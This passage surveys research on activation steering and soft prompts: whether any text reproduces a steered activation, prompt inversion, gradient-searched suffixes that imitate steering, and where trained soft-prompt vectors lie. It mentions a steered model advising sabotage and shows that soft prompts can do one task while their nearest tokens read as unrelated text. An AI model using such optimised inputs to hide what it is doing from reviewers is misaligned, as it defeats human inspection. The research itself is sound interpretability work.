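The assumption of exact arithmetic matters more. If a computer stores each of 4,096 coordinates in 16 bits, there are 2^65,536 possible activations, a number with about 19,700 digits. A context of 8,192 tokens allows far more possible texts, a number with about 42,000 digits. Some texts must therefore share an activation, and we can't rule out by counting alone that some text produces a steered activation.

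Such collisions seem extremely rare among ordinary texts. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. Rounding the weights to 4 bits produced no collisions in the models they tested. Von Strauss rounded the activations instead, and found no collisions at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

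The unreachable points exist because text is discrete, not because transformers cannot produce them. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that a block which normalises its input and adds its output to the stream can produce any vector if its input vectors are unrestricted. The theorem about steering therefore does not extend to soft prompts, whose vectors need not match any token's embedding.

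### The inversion test

Nikolaou and colleagues also developed a method, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from its activations. An activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so SipIt can work through the prompt in order. At each position, it tries tokens until one reproduces the given activation, then keeps that token and moves on. In GPT-2 small, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, taking 28 seconds on average for 20 tokens.

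Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using two steering vectors and ten prompts for each. SipIt recovered the prompts from natural activations in all three models, but it failed at the first token every time when given steered activations. A version of Llama 3.2 1B with 4-bit weights gave similar results.

They then took the nearest token at each position instead of requiring a match. This usually reconstructed the original prompt exactly. In one example, a steered model recommended sabotage to someone who wanted to get ahead at work. The reconstructed prompt was the same request for career advice, and the model answered it normally without steering.

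Failure at the first token shows only that no single token at the start of a text produces the steered activation. A longer text might produce it at a later position, but SipIt doesn't search for such texts because it assumes that the new prompt has the same length as the original.

We would also expect the nearest token to be the original one. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt still recovers the prompt if the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the candidates' activations. A much longer steering vector can leave the nearest token unchanged too. Suppose another token's activation lies a distance D from the original, and the steering vector has a cosine of c with the line between them. The other token becomes the nearer one only when the addition is longer than

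D / (2c)

With c = 0.1, the added vector must be more than five times as long as the distance between the two activations. Mishra and colleagues found that the reconstruction stayed close to the original prompt even at high steering strengths, and they interpret this as a sign that steering causes unnatural shifts. But any vector nearly perpendicular to the differences between tokens would give the same result, whether or not the shift was natural.

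### A tiny nudge fails the same test

Adding a random vector a billionth as long as the activation also moves it, almost surely, to a point that no text produces. The theorem therefore applies equally to strong steering and to a change too small to affect any prediction. It does not show that steered activations are far from natural ones, or that the model handles them differently.

Exact equality is hard to achieve even without steering. The same prompt can give slightly different activations when a computer processes it alongside others, because the order of the arithmetic changes. Mishra and colleagues therefore counted a token as a match when its distance was about ten times smaller than that of the next-best token. (They did confirm distances of exactly zero when running single inputs.)

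Counting also says little about how close a text could come. If N points were spread evenly through a ball of radius R in d dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest one would be roughly

R N^(−1/d)

For Llama 3 8B, this distance is 75% of the radius for texts of 100 tokens, 6% for texts of 1,000, and less than a ten-billionth for texts of 8,192. Natural activations are not spread evenly, so these figures are not estimates of the real distances. But they show that a finite set of texts could in principle come extremely close to every point. Whether real texts do depends on how their activations are arranged. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate closeness to future work.

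### Searching for a text that comes close

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis from ETH Zurich, approaches the problem from the other side by searching for text whose activations resemble steered ones. One of its tasks was to make a model answer English prompts in German. For each prompt, the thesis

1. added a German steering vector, multiplied by a strength α, at the template tokens between the user's text and the response;
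2. recorded the resulting activations at four layers;
3. searched for a suffix of 20 tokens that, placed after the prompt, would bring the unsteered model's activations at those template tokens as close as possible to the recorded ones.

The search used gradients to suggest token replacements and kept the best of 512 candidates at each of 250 steps. A second version replaced the 20 tokens with 20 continuous vectors, as in a soft prompt. These are the shares of 30 test prompts that the models answered in German:

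| Intervention | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at the template tokens, α = 2 | 90.0% | – |
| Text suffix, α = 2 | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Text suffix, α = 1 | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| Continuous suffix, α = 2 | 93.3% | 70.0% |
| Continuous suffix, α = 1 | 96.7% | 93.3% |

In Gemma, the text suffix was almost as effective as the steering vector it imitated. The continuous suffixes came closer to the target activations than any text suffix did. Qwen's lower score with a continuous suffix at α = 2 came from empty responses, perhaps because the target was too extreme. Replacing each continuous vector with its nearest token produced no German answers, so a continuous solution does not necessarily have a text with a similar effect near it.

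The thesis also reversed the procedure by making a steering vector from the effect of a suffix. It subtracted the activations without a suffix from those with one and averaged the differences over the 30 prompts. At α = 2, the resulting vector made Gemma answer in German 80% of the time.

These results are consistent with the theorem, because no suffix matched the target exactly. For a suffix shared by 20 prompts, the distance to the target fell quickly at first and changed little after about 100 steps. The search also had to match only the template tokens, whereas the theorem concerns a vector added at every position. Because a prefix can also influence the prompt's own positions, the thesis also reports a prefix search that tried to match those. With these positions included, Gemma's share of German answers at α = 2 fell from 60% to 33%.

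German is also an easy behaviour to produce with text, since a prompt can ask for it. To judge how much the search achieved, we would need to know how close the activations from an ordinary request for German are to the steered ones. The thesis did not report this comparison. It did use "Please answer in German" as a starting point for the search, but this made little difference to the final success rates.

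### Matching activations and matching behaviour

If two runs have the same activations at every position in one layer, the rest of the computation and the output are identical. If only the last position matches, the output can still differ, because later attention blocks also use activations from the other positions.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) gives an exact condition for a related case. Its method adds a vector r to one prefix token's input to the value computation and rescales how much attention that token receives. For an activation h, the attention block then adds c + Mr, where c and M both depend on h. To match the addition p that an ordinary prompt would cause, r must satisfy

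Mr = p − c

For one activation, this is a system of d equations in d unknowns, which has a solution whenever M is invertible. For two activations, the same r must satisfy 2d equations, which is usually impossible. An r that gives a match at one activation therefore generally doesn't give one at the next, and the same is true of a steering vector chosen to reach one natural activation.

A text can reproduce a steered model's behaviour without matching its activations. Models often give nearly the same output for quite different activations, as the plateaus around natural activations show. In the thesis, a language model rewrote the shared suffix as readable text halfway through the search. With this step, Gemma's share of German answers on 30 new prompts rose from 73% to 97%, although the final distance to the target activations was not noticeably different. Distance to a steered activation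 is therefore an imperfect predictor of whether a text will have the same effect.

Different steering vectors can produce similar activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained steering methods to imitate the effect of prompts. Methods that steered at all layers could produce activations close to the prompt's, even though their vectors had low cosine similarity to one another. Because the residual stream is a running sum, different sequences of additions can lead to nearly the same activation.

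### How much of a prompt's effect is a shift

To judge how far a steered activation is from a natural one, it helps to know how prompts themselves move activations. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave three language models and three vision-language models the same texts or images with two different instructions, such as naming a story's topic and naming its emotion. They then looked for a map from the last-token activations under instruction A to those under instruction B. The maps became more flexible in five stages:

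1. a translation, which adds the same vector to every activation;
2. a rotation or reflection, with one scaling factor for all directions;
3. a separate scaling factor for each axis after the rotation;
4. any linear map plus a constant, called an affine map;
5. a small neural network.

The best translation is the difference of means, which is the average activation under B minus the average under A. On held-out texts and images, it explained the largest share of the change, especially in early layers. The affine stage added the next largest share, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. The other two stages added little.

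This suggests a way to measure the closeness that the theorem does not specify. If translation explains a share R² of the squared change, the typical distance between the shifted activations and their natural counterparts under B is √(1 − R²) times what it was before the shift. With an R² of 0.75, half the distance would remain. The nearest natural activation could be closer, since another text might produce a better match.

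A translation shifts every activation by the same amount, so it can't change their positions relative to one another. An instruction to name the emotion moves the activations for sad stories closer to each other and away from those for happy ones. Rotation with uniform scaling can't produce this regrouping either, but an affine map can, and it was the first stage to nearly recover the arrangement under B.

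Cheng and Kriegeskorte also tested the maps by replacing the last-token activation at one layer and letting the model continue with instruction A still in its context. Translation alone changed the models' answers substantially, and each further stage brought them closer to the answers for B. In one test on a vision-language model, A was a question about the capital of France and B was a question about how many people were in an image. Translation changed the answer from "Paris" to "two" for images with quite different numbers of people. With rotation and uniform scaling added, the answer matched the one from B's actual activation for five of seven example images. Translation apparently made the model answer with a number, but getting the right number also required a change that depended on the image's own activation.

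These maps were fitted to short instructions and a single token position, and some depended on the data. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted the maps for Llama 3 8B on emotional stories and applied them to passages in different writing styles, translation explained much less of the change in the deeper layers. A steering vector computed from one set of texts may therefore approximate a prompt's effect well on similar texts but less well on others.

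## Where soft-prompt vectors lie

A soft prompt's vectors enter the model at the same point as word embeddings, but training can put them anywhere in the space. Their final position depends on their starting point, the size of the training steps and the model.

### Prompt tuning and prefix tuning

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, froze the weights of T5, a family of Google models, and put between 1 and 150 trainable vectors in front of the embedded input. They used gradient descent to adjust only these vectors, to make the model give the right answers. In the largest T5, which has 11 billion weights, each vector has 4,096 numbers. On a set of language-understanding tests, training 100 vectors per task for this model matched the results of retraining the whole model.

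Prefix tuning (Li and Liang, 2021) trains separate vectors for every layer instead of letting the model compute those in later layers from those in the first. For 20 positions in Llama 3 8B, this means training about 2.6 million numbers instead of 81,920.

Lester and colleagues initialised soft prompts in three ways: with random coordinates between −0.5 and 0.5, with the embeddings of common tokens, and with the embeddings of the task's answer words. In the smaller models, answer words worked best and random coordinates worst, but the difference vanished in the largest model. According to the survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), Li and Liang found that prefixes are especially sensitive to initialisation when training data are scarce.

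The learning rate determines how far training can move the vectors. Lester and colleagues used 0.3, which is 300 times the rate they used for retraining T5's own weights. Early in training, each step of their optimiser, Adafactor, changes a typical coordinate by about the learning rate. In 4,096 dimensions, the length of such a step is about 0.3 × √4,096 ≈ 19, while their random starting vectors have a norm of about 18. A single early step can therefore move a vector by about its own length.

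Even so, the answer words often remained among the nearest words after training. Sedov, Kadamba and Hachalli Karanam (2024) also found that the starting point strongly affects where the vectors end up, though models could use vectors from entirely new regions. In *WARP* (2021), which trains prompts for models that fill in blanks, the words nearest the trained vectors were mostly unrelated fragments, while the vectors for one task had hardly moved from where they started.

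### What a prefix does to attention

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out how a prefix changes an attention head's output. Take one head at position i of the text, and let sᵢⱼ be its score for text position j. Without a prefix, the attention weights are

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ)

A prefix vector with score sᵢₚ adds one term to the denominator and leaves the numerator alone. If wᵢ is the weight the head now gives to the prefix, the new weights on the text are

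a′ᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢₚ) + Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ)) = (1 − wᵢ) aᵢⱼ

Suppose that without the prefix, the head gives "France" 60% of its attention and "capital" 40%. If the prefix takes 20%, the two words receive 48% and 32%, which is still a ratio of 3 to 2.

Let tᵢ be the head's output without the prefix, and b the vector it copies from the prefix position. With the prefix, the output is

t′ᵢ = (1 − wᵢ) tᵢ + wᵢ b

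The prefix scales down what the head takes from the text and adds a bias in the direction of b, which is the same for every text. This also holds for a soft prompt at the start of the input to a model such as Llama, because earlier positions cannot attend to later ones. If the soft prompt comes after the text, its vectors can attend to the text, so b depends on the text beyond the first layer.

With k prefix vectors, the bias can vary within k dimensions, depending on how the head divides its attention among them. In LLaMA, Petrov and colleagues found that this division hardly changed between inputs, so the bias varied little within those dimensions. They suggest that each vector must both attract attention and supply a useful bias, and that these two requirements compete.

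The result applies to a single head whose inputs from the text stay fixed. A block has many heads, each with its own wᵢ and b, so its total output is not simply a scaled copy of the old one plus one fixed direction. After the first layer, the text's activations have also changed, which can alter how later heads divide their attention within the text.

Petrov and colleagues demonstrated this limitation with a small transformer trained to sort numbers in ascending order. Retraining its weights taught it to sort in descending order, but adding a prefix did not, because the model's single attention head still attended to the smallest numbers first. They conclude that prefixes can bring out or combine existing skills but cannot teach tasks that need new attention patterns.

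Within those limits, free vectors can still produce more distinct completions than tokens can. Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn and got 24,426 different completions. By adjusting a single free vector, they found 46,812 different ten-token completions, and their search was not exhaustive.

### A steering vector whose strength depends on attention

Subtracting the two outputs gives the change that the prefix causes in one head:

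t′ᵢ − tᵢ = wᵢ (b − tᵢ)

The constant direction b corresponds to v in the steering method that adds λv to the residual stream, but the strength of b, wᵢ, varies from token to token. The prefix also removes a fraction wᵢ of what the head would otherwise have copied from the text.

This strength can fade as a text grows. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) gives the total attention on L soft vectors among n ordinary tokens as

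w = L / (L + n eᵍ)

where g measures how much higher the ordinary tokens score on average. If g is 0, 20 soft vectors receive 17% of the attention in a text of 100 tokens, but only 2% in a text of 1,000. To keep half of the attention at 1,000 tokens, their scores would have to be about 3.9 higher than those of ordinary tokens. A steering vector added at every position does not fade in this way, because a head copies it from wherever it attends.

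The size of the bias also has a limit. In a model with RMSNorm, doubling a soft vector does not change what the first layer copies from it. The head's output always lies on the straight line between tᵢ and b. A steering vector, by contrast, can be as long as one likes. (A prefix that supplies keys and values directly bypasses the normalisation and has no such limit.)

Steering can also shift a head's attention from the few tokens it relies on to the rest, whereas a prefix doesn't change the relative attention among the text's tokens within the same layer. A soft prompt obeys the same equations as an ordinary instruction placed before the text, so it affects the text's activations through the same mechanism, but it can contribute unusual values.

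### The nearest word is a poor guide

One way to interpret a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the nearest token. Lester and colleagues found that the five words nearest to a trained vector were often similar in meaning, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". For prompts trained on yes-or-no questions, many of which were about science, the nearest words often included "science" and "technology". However, the nearest words made little sense when read in sequence.

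Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that a soft prompt can perform one task while its nearest tokens describe another. They took GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and five text-classification tasks. For each task, they trained soft prompts to stay near 62 unrelated texts, including instructions for other tasks, random sentences and a piece of computer code. Each prompt started at the embeddings of its target text, and training minimised

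task loss + γ ‖P − E‖² / L

where P contains the L soft vectors, E the embeddings of the target text, and γ was 0.01. On four of the tasks, the nearest tokens matched the target text with an average word overlap of at least 94%, and accuracy fell by 2% or less relative to prompts without the penalty. On the fifth, the overlap was 86% and the loss 2.3%. In sentiment classification of film reviews, for example, accuracy went from 92.4% to 91.9%.

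Prompts that stayed near a correct description of their task did no better than those near irrelevant text. Keeping a prompt near its target text reduced accuracy by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest. Very short prompts were harder to keep near their target, and with four vectors the overlap with the target text fell below 60%. These experiments show that soft prompts can perform a task while lying near irrelevant text, though ordinary training may not produce such prompts.

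High-dimensional geometry makes this less surprising. Like a steered activation, a soft vector can move far and still have the same nearest token if it moves nearly at right angles to the lines towards other tokens.

*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) found that vectors can turn far from their starting token and still have it as their nearest token. In every model tested, the starting token was still the nearest for 84% to 100% of the vectors. Yet in five models, the median cosine similarity to that token was only 0.25 to 0.34, an angle of 70 to 75 degrees. Among 128,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the closest to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.07. A cosine of 0.25 is therefore easily enough to keep the starting token nearest, even though the component along that token makes up only about 6% of the vector's squared length.

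GPT-OSS was the exception, with a cosine of 0.999, but its soft prompt still changed the student model's predictions, making the student more likely to write "But" or "Check" instead of moving straight on to the next result. Cosine measures only direction, so the vectors may have moved farther if their length also changed.

The nearest word sometimes contains useful information. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts for vision-language models and then replaced each vector with its nearest text token. Most of the improvement remained, but the continuous suffixes fitted to steered activations stopped producing German answers after the same replacement. The nearest words are therefore worth testing as a prompt, but a plausible list of them doesn't establish what a soft prompt does.

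### Learned visual words

In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) tested how far a vector must move from a word's embedding to mean something else. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates images; OWL-v2, which finds objects in images; and a version of CLIP, which classifies images. They trained 4,800 new word vectors for 40 visual concepts, starting each from an anchor, the embedding of an existing word. They kept each new vector within a set distance of its anchor: 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 times the distance from the anchor to its closest neighbour in the vocabulary.

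Performance stopped improving at a distance of 0.5D from the anchor word. At that distance, the anchor must still be the nearest word, since every other word is at least D from the anchor and so at least 0.5D from the vector. Vectors anchored to unrelated words did as well as those anchored to the concept's own name, so a vector close to "cat" could represent a vase well.

The new vectors had much of their effect late in the text encoder, the transformer that processes the prompt. When Trabucco and colleagues trained a vector for "sombrero" near "strawberry" and used only the encoder's early layers, Stable Diffusion generated strawberries. It generated a sombrero only when they included the last layers. A vector that is close to a word's vector at the input can therefore lead to activations quite different from that word's deeper in the model.

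Large random changes to an activation often leave the output almost unchanged, but training searches for the few directions to which the model is sensitive. Trabucco and colleagues compare the trained vectors to adversarial attacks, which are small changes chosen to make a model fail. A linear map from one model's embedding space to another's worked well for ordinary words but poorly for the trained vectors. This suggests that the vectors depend on details of a particular model rather than on a meaning that the models share. The models tested use text encoders, not language models that generate text, so the distance of 0.5D may not apply elsewhere.

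### Regions away from the vocabulary

Unconstrained soft prompts can also end up far from every word's embedding. In *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those that contain natural language. They argue that reading soft prompts as text may therefore be misleading. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes this result as soft prompts being out of distribution relative to the vocabulary's embeddings.

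The blog post *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (April 2026) trained a soft prompt to make Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, concise. The tokens nearest to the trained vectors were "London" and unrelated words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with cosine similarities of about 0.09. Gemma 3 4B has a width of 2,560 and a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, and the closest of that many random directions would also have a cosine similarity of about 0.09. By this measure, the trained vectors were no closer to the vocabulary than random vectors would be.

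Soft-prompt vectors that start far from the vocabulary may still lead to natural activations in later layers, since each layer adds to the vectors and the vectors for ordinary words also change a great deal. But *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) found that soft prefixes could change activations in ways that no tokens could. They were effective even in untrained networks, which have no learned word meanings.

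### When random vectors do as well as trained ones

If a soft prompt works because of what training put into it, random vectors should work less well. *From Noise to Diversity* tested this by drawing every coordinate from a normal distribution with the same overall mean and variance as the entries of the embedding table. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation was 0.0226, giving vectors a norm of about 1.35.

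These vectors match the typical size of embedding entries but not the directions of real token embeddings. A version that also matched the mean and variance of each coordinate gave similar results, so sharing the vocabulary's common offset seems to matter little.

The researchers then replaced the vectors from three existing methods with random ones, keeping their number and position the same. TTSV trains 20 vectors to make the model's predictions less uncertain, LTPO adjusts 8 vectors for each problem to increase the model's confidence, and SoftCoT uses a second model to produce 4 vectors. These are percentages of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

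| Method | 1.5B model, trained | 1.5B, random | 1.5B, coordinates shuffled | 7B model, trained | 7B, random | 7B, coordinates shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTSV | 72.3 | 75.1 | 71.9 | 83.6 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| LTPO | 74.1 | 73.8 | 74.0 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 83.2 |
| SoftCoT | 72.9 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 83.7 | 82.5 | 83.7 |

With 500 problems, an accuracy near 73% has a sampling error of about two points, so none of these differences is large. But the same models scored 73.0% and 83.2% with no soft prompt, so training had produced hardly any improvement for random vectors to match. TTSV and LTPO also optimise the model's certainty rather than the correctness of its answers, so there may have been little for the vectors to learn.

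In the 7B model, TTSV's vectors may not have moved far. The learning rate was 0.00001, and the optimiser changes a coordinate by roughly that much per step, so moving a coordinate by 0.0226 would take more than 2,000 steps in the same direction.

To check that the models were not ignoring the vectors, the researchers trained TTSV in the 1.5B model with a learning rate 1,000 times higher, and accuracy fell to 4.2%. But accuracy stayed between 73.5% and 74.3% when they rescaled random vectors to between a quarter and four times the usual norm, probably partly because of RMSNorm. The number of vectors mattered more than their norm, and using 128 lowered accuracy to 71.1%.

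The largest gains came from a model prompted in the wrong format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model without chat training, scored 34.4% on MATH-500 when its prompts used a chat template. Adding random vectors before the template raised the score to 61.6%. The same model scored 61.4% on plain-text prompts without random vectors, so the vectors had only undone the harm from the template.

Random vectors can also lower accuracy. In plain text, placing them after the question cut the 7B base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 84.2% to 54.1%. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, placing them after the question did not lower GSM8K accuracy, but placing them before the beginning-of-text marker lowered it from 85.8% to 76.3%, possibly because the marker was no longer in the first position, where it normally serves as an attention sink.

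Even without learned content, random vectors can usefully vary the model's solutions by changing which first words are most likely. The 1.5B instruct model solved 20.0% of 30 competition problems at least once in 16 ordinary attempts, and 36.7% when each attempt used new random vectors. Raising the sampling temperature, the usual way to get more varied answers, gave at most 23.3%.

A gain from a soft prompt is therefore not enough to show that its vectors contain task knowledge. One should compare the soft prompt with no prompt, with random vectors of the same number and norm, and with its own starting values. Some soft prompts clearly outperform their starting values. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, one rose from 2% at its random initialisation to 78% after 40 updates.

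### Soft prompts inside a phrase

A soft prompt usually comes before the text and has no grammatical role. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* instead trained four vectors to fill the gap in phrases such as "Be ___", "Act ___" and "You should ___", using a different phrase at each training step. Training brought the model's predictions closer to those of a copy that had been given a known instruction or a steering vector. The table shows the share of the KL divergence between the original model and this copy that the soft prompt removed, and the number of SAE latents at layer 17 that it shared with the target. The post gives no KL figures for Spanish.

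| Target | KL removed, in front | KL removed, in a phrase | Latents active for the target | Shared, in front | Shared, in a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be concise" | 97% | 99% | 532 | 5 | 36 |
| Answer in Spanish | – | – | 210 | 10 | 27 |
| Steering vector for a literary persona | 76% | 66% | 3,579 | 21 | 73 |

For the steering vector, the SAE's reconstruction error at the soft-prompt positions fell from 0.209 to 0.053 when the soft-prompt vectors were inside a phrase. The error roughly measures how far activations are from those of ordinary text, which the SAE learned to reconstruct. Part of the fall could reflect weaker steering, since the soft prompt also matched less of the target behaviour. But for conciseness, where the error was about 50 times that of random tokens when the vectors were in front, putting them inside a phrase reduced the error without weakening the behaviour.

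The model could also describe the vectors more accurately when they were inside a phrase. When asked what the conciseness prompt meant, it answered "Be concise" for the version inside a phrase, but gave vague answers such as "Rewrite" for the version in front. For the literary persona, it suggested imitating the novelist J. G. Ballard, but it also named characters who do not exist.

A phrase could help in two ways. The soft vectors can attend to real words before them, which moves their activations towards those of a normal instruction, and varying the phrase during training rules out vectors that work only in one setting. The experiment did not separate these effects. It covered three targets in one 4-billion-parameter model, and even inside a phrase the soft prompts shared only 2% to 13% of the target's latents. The 3,579 latents for the steering vector are also hard to interpret, because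 an SAE can easily misrepresent such vectors.

### Choosing a start, a penalty and a phrase

Initialising from real tokens is a sensible default, especially in small models or with few examples. For classification, the answer words are a good starting point. Good solutions exist near many unrelated words, so the starting words need not describe the task, and a starting word that is still close to the vector after training does not necessarily explain the prompt.

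To the extent that a soft-prompt vector's length does not affect the model's output, the gradient is at right angles to the vector, so each plain gradient step makes the vector slightly longer. Later steps of the same size then turn it less. A penalty on the norm can prevent this growth, but it does not bring the vector closer to any word's embedding. It pulls the vector towards the origin, whereas GPT-J's embeddings, for example, lie around a point 1.7 away from the origin.

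A better way to keep vectors near the vocabulary is to penalise their distance from a chosen token, as Khashabi and colleagues did, or to set a maximum distance, as Trabucco and colleagues did. Both methods preserved most of the performance. Neither keeps the activations in later layers natural. If that is the aim, those activations should be measured directly, for example by comparing their SAE error with the error on ordinary text.

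A different kind of penalty acts on the distances between the soft vectors. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution*, report that such a penalty sped up training and improved accuracy. They motivate it with the finding that more compact prompts perform better. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy and a measure of how long separate points stay unconnected as the radius around them grows. But this measure is larger when the points are farther apart, so the correlation links higher accuracy to more spread-out prompts. The vectors also started in a tight cluster, so both their spread and the model's accuracy could have grown during training without one causing the other.

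The evidence favours keeping the model's usual opening marker first and placing the soft vectors where an ordinary word would fit. Training with several phrases takes little extra work and may make the result easier to check. Placing the soft vectors in front may still work better for reproducing a steering vector as closely as possible, as it did for the literary persona.
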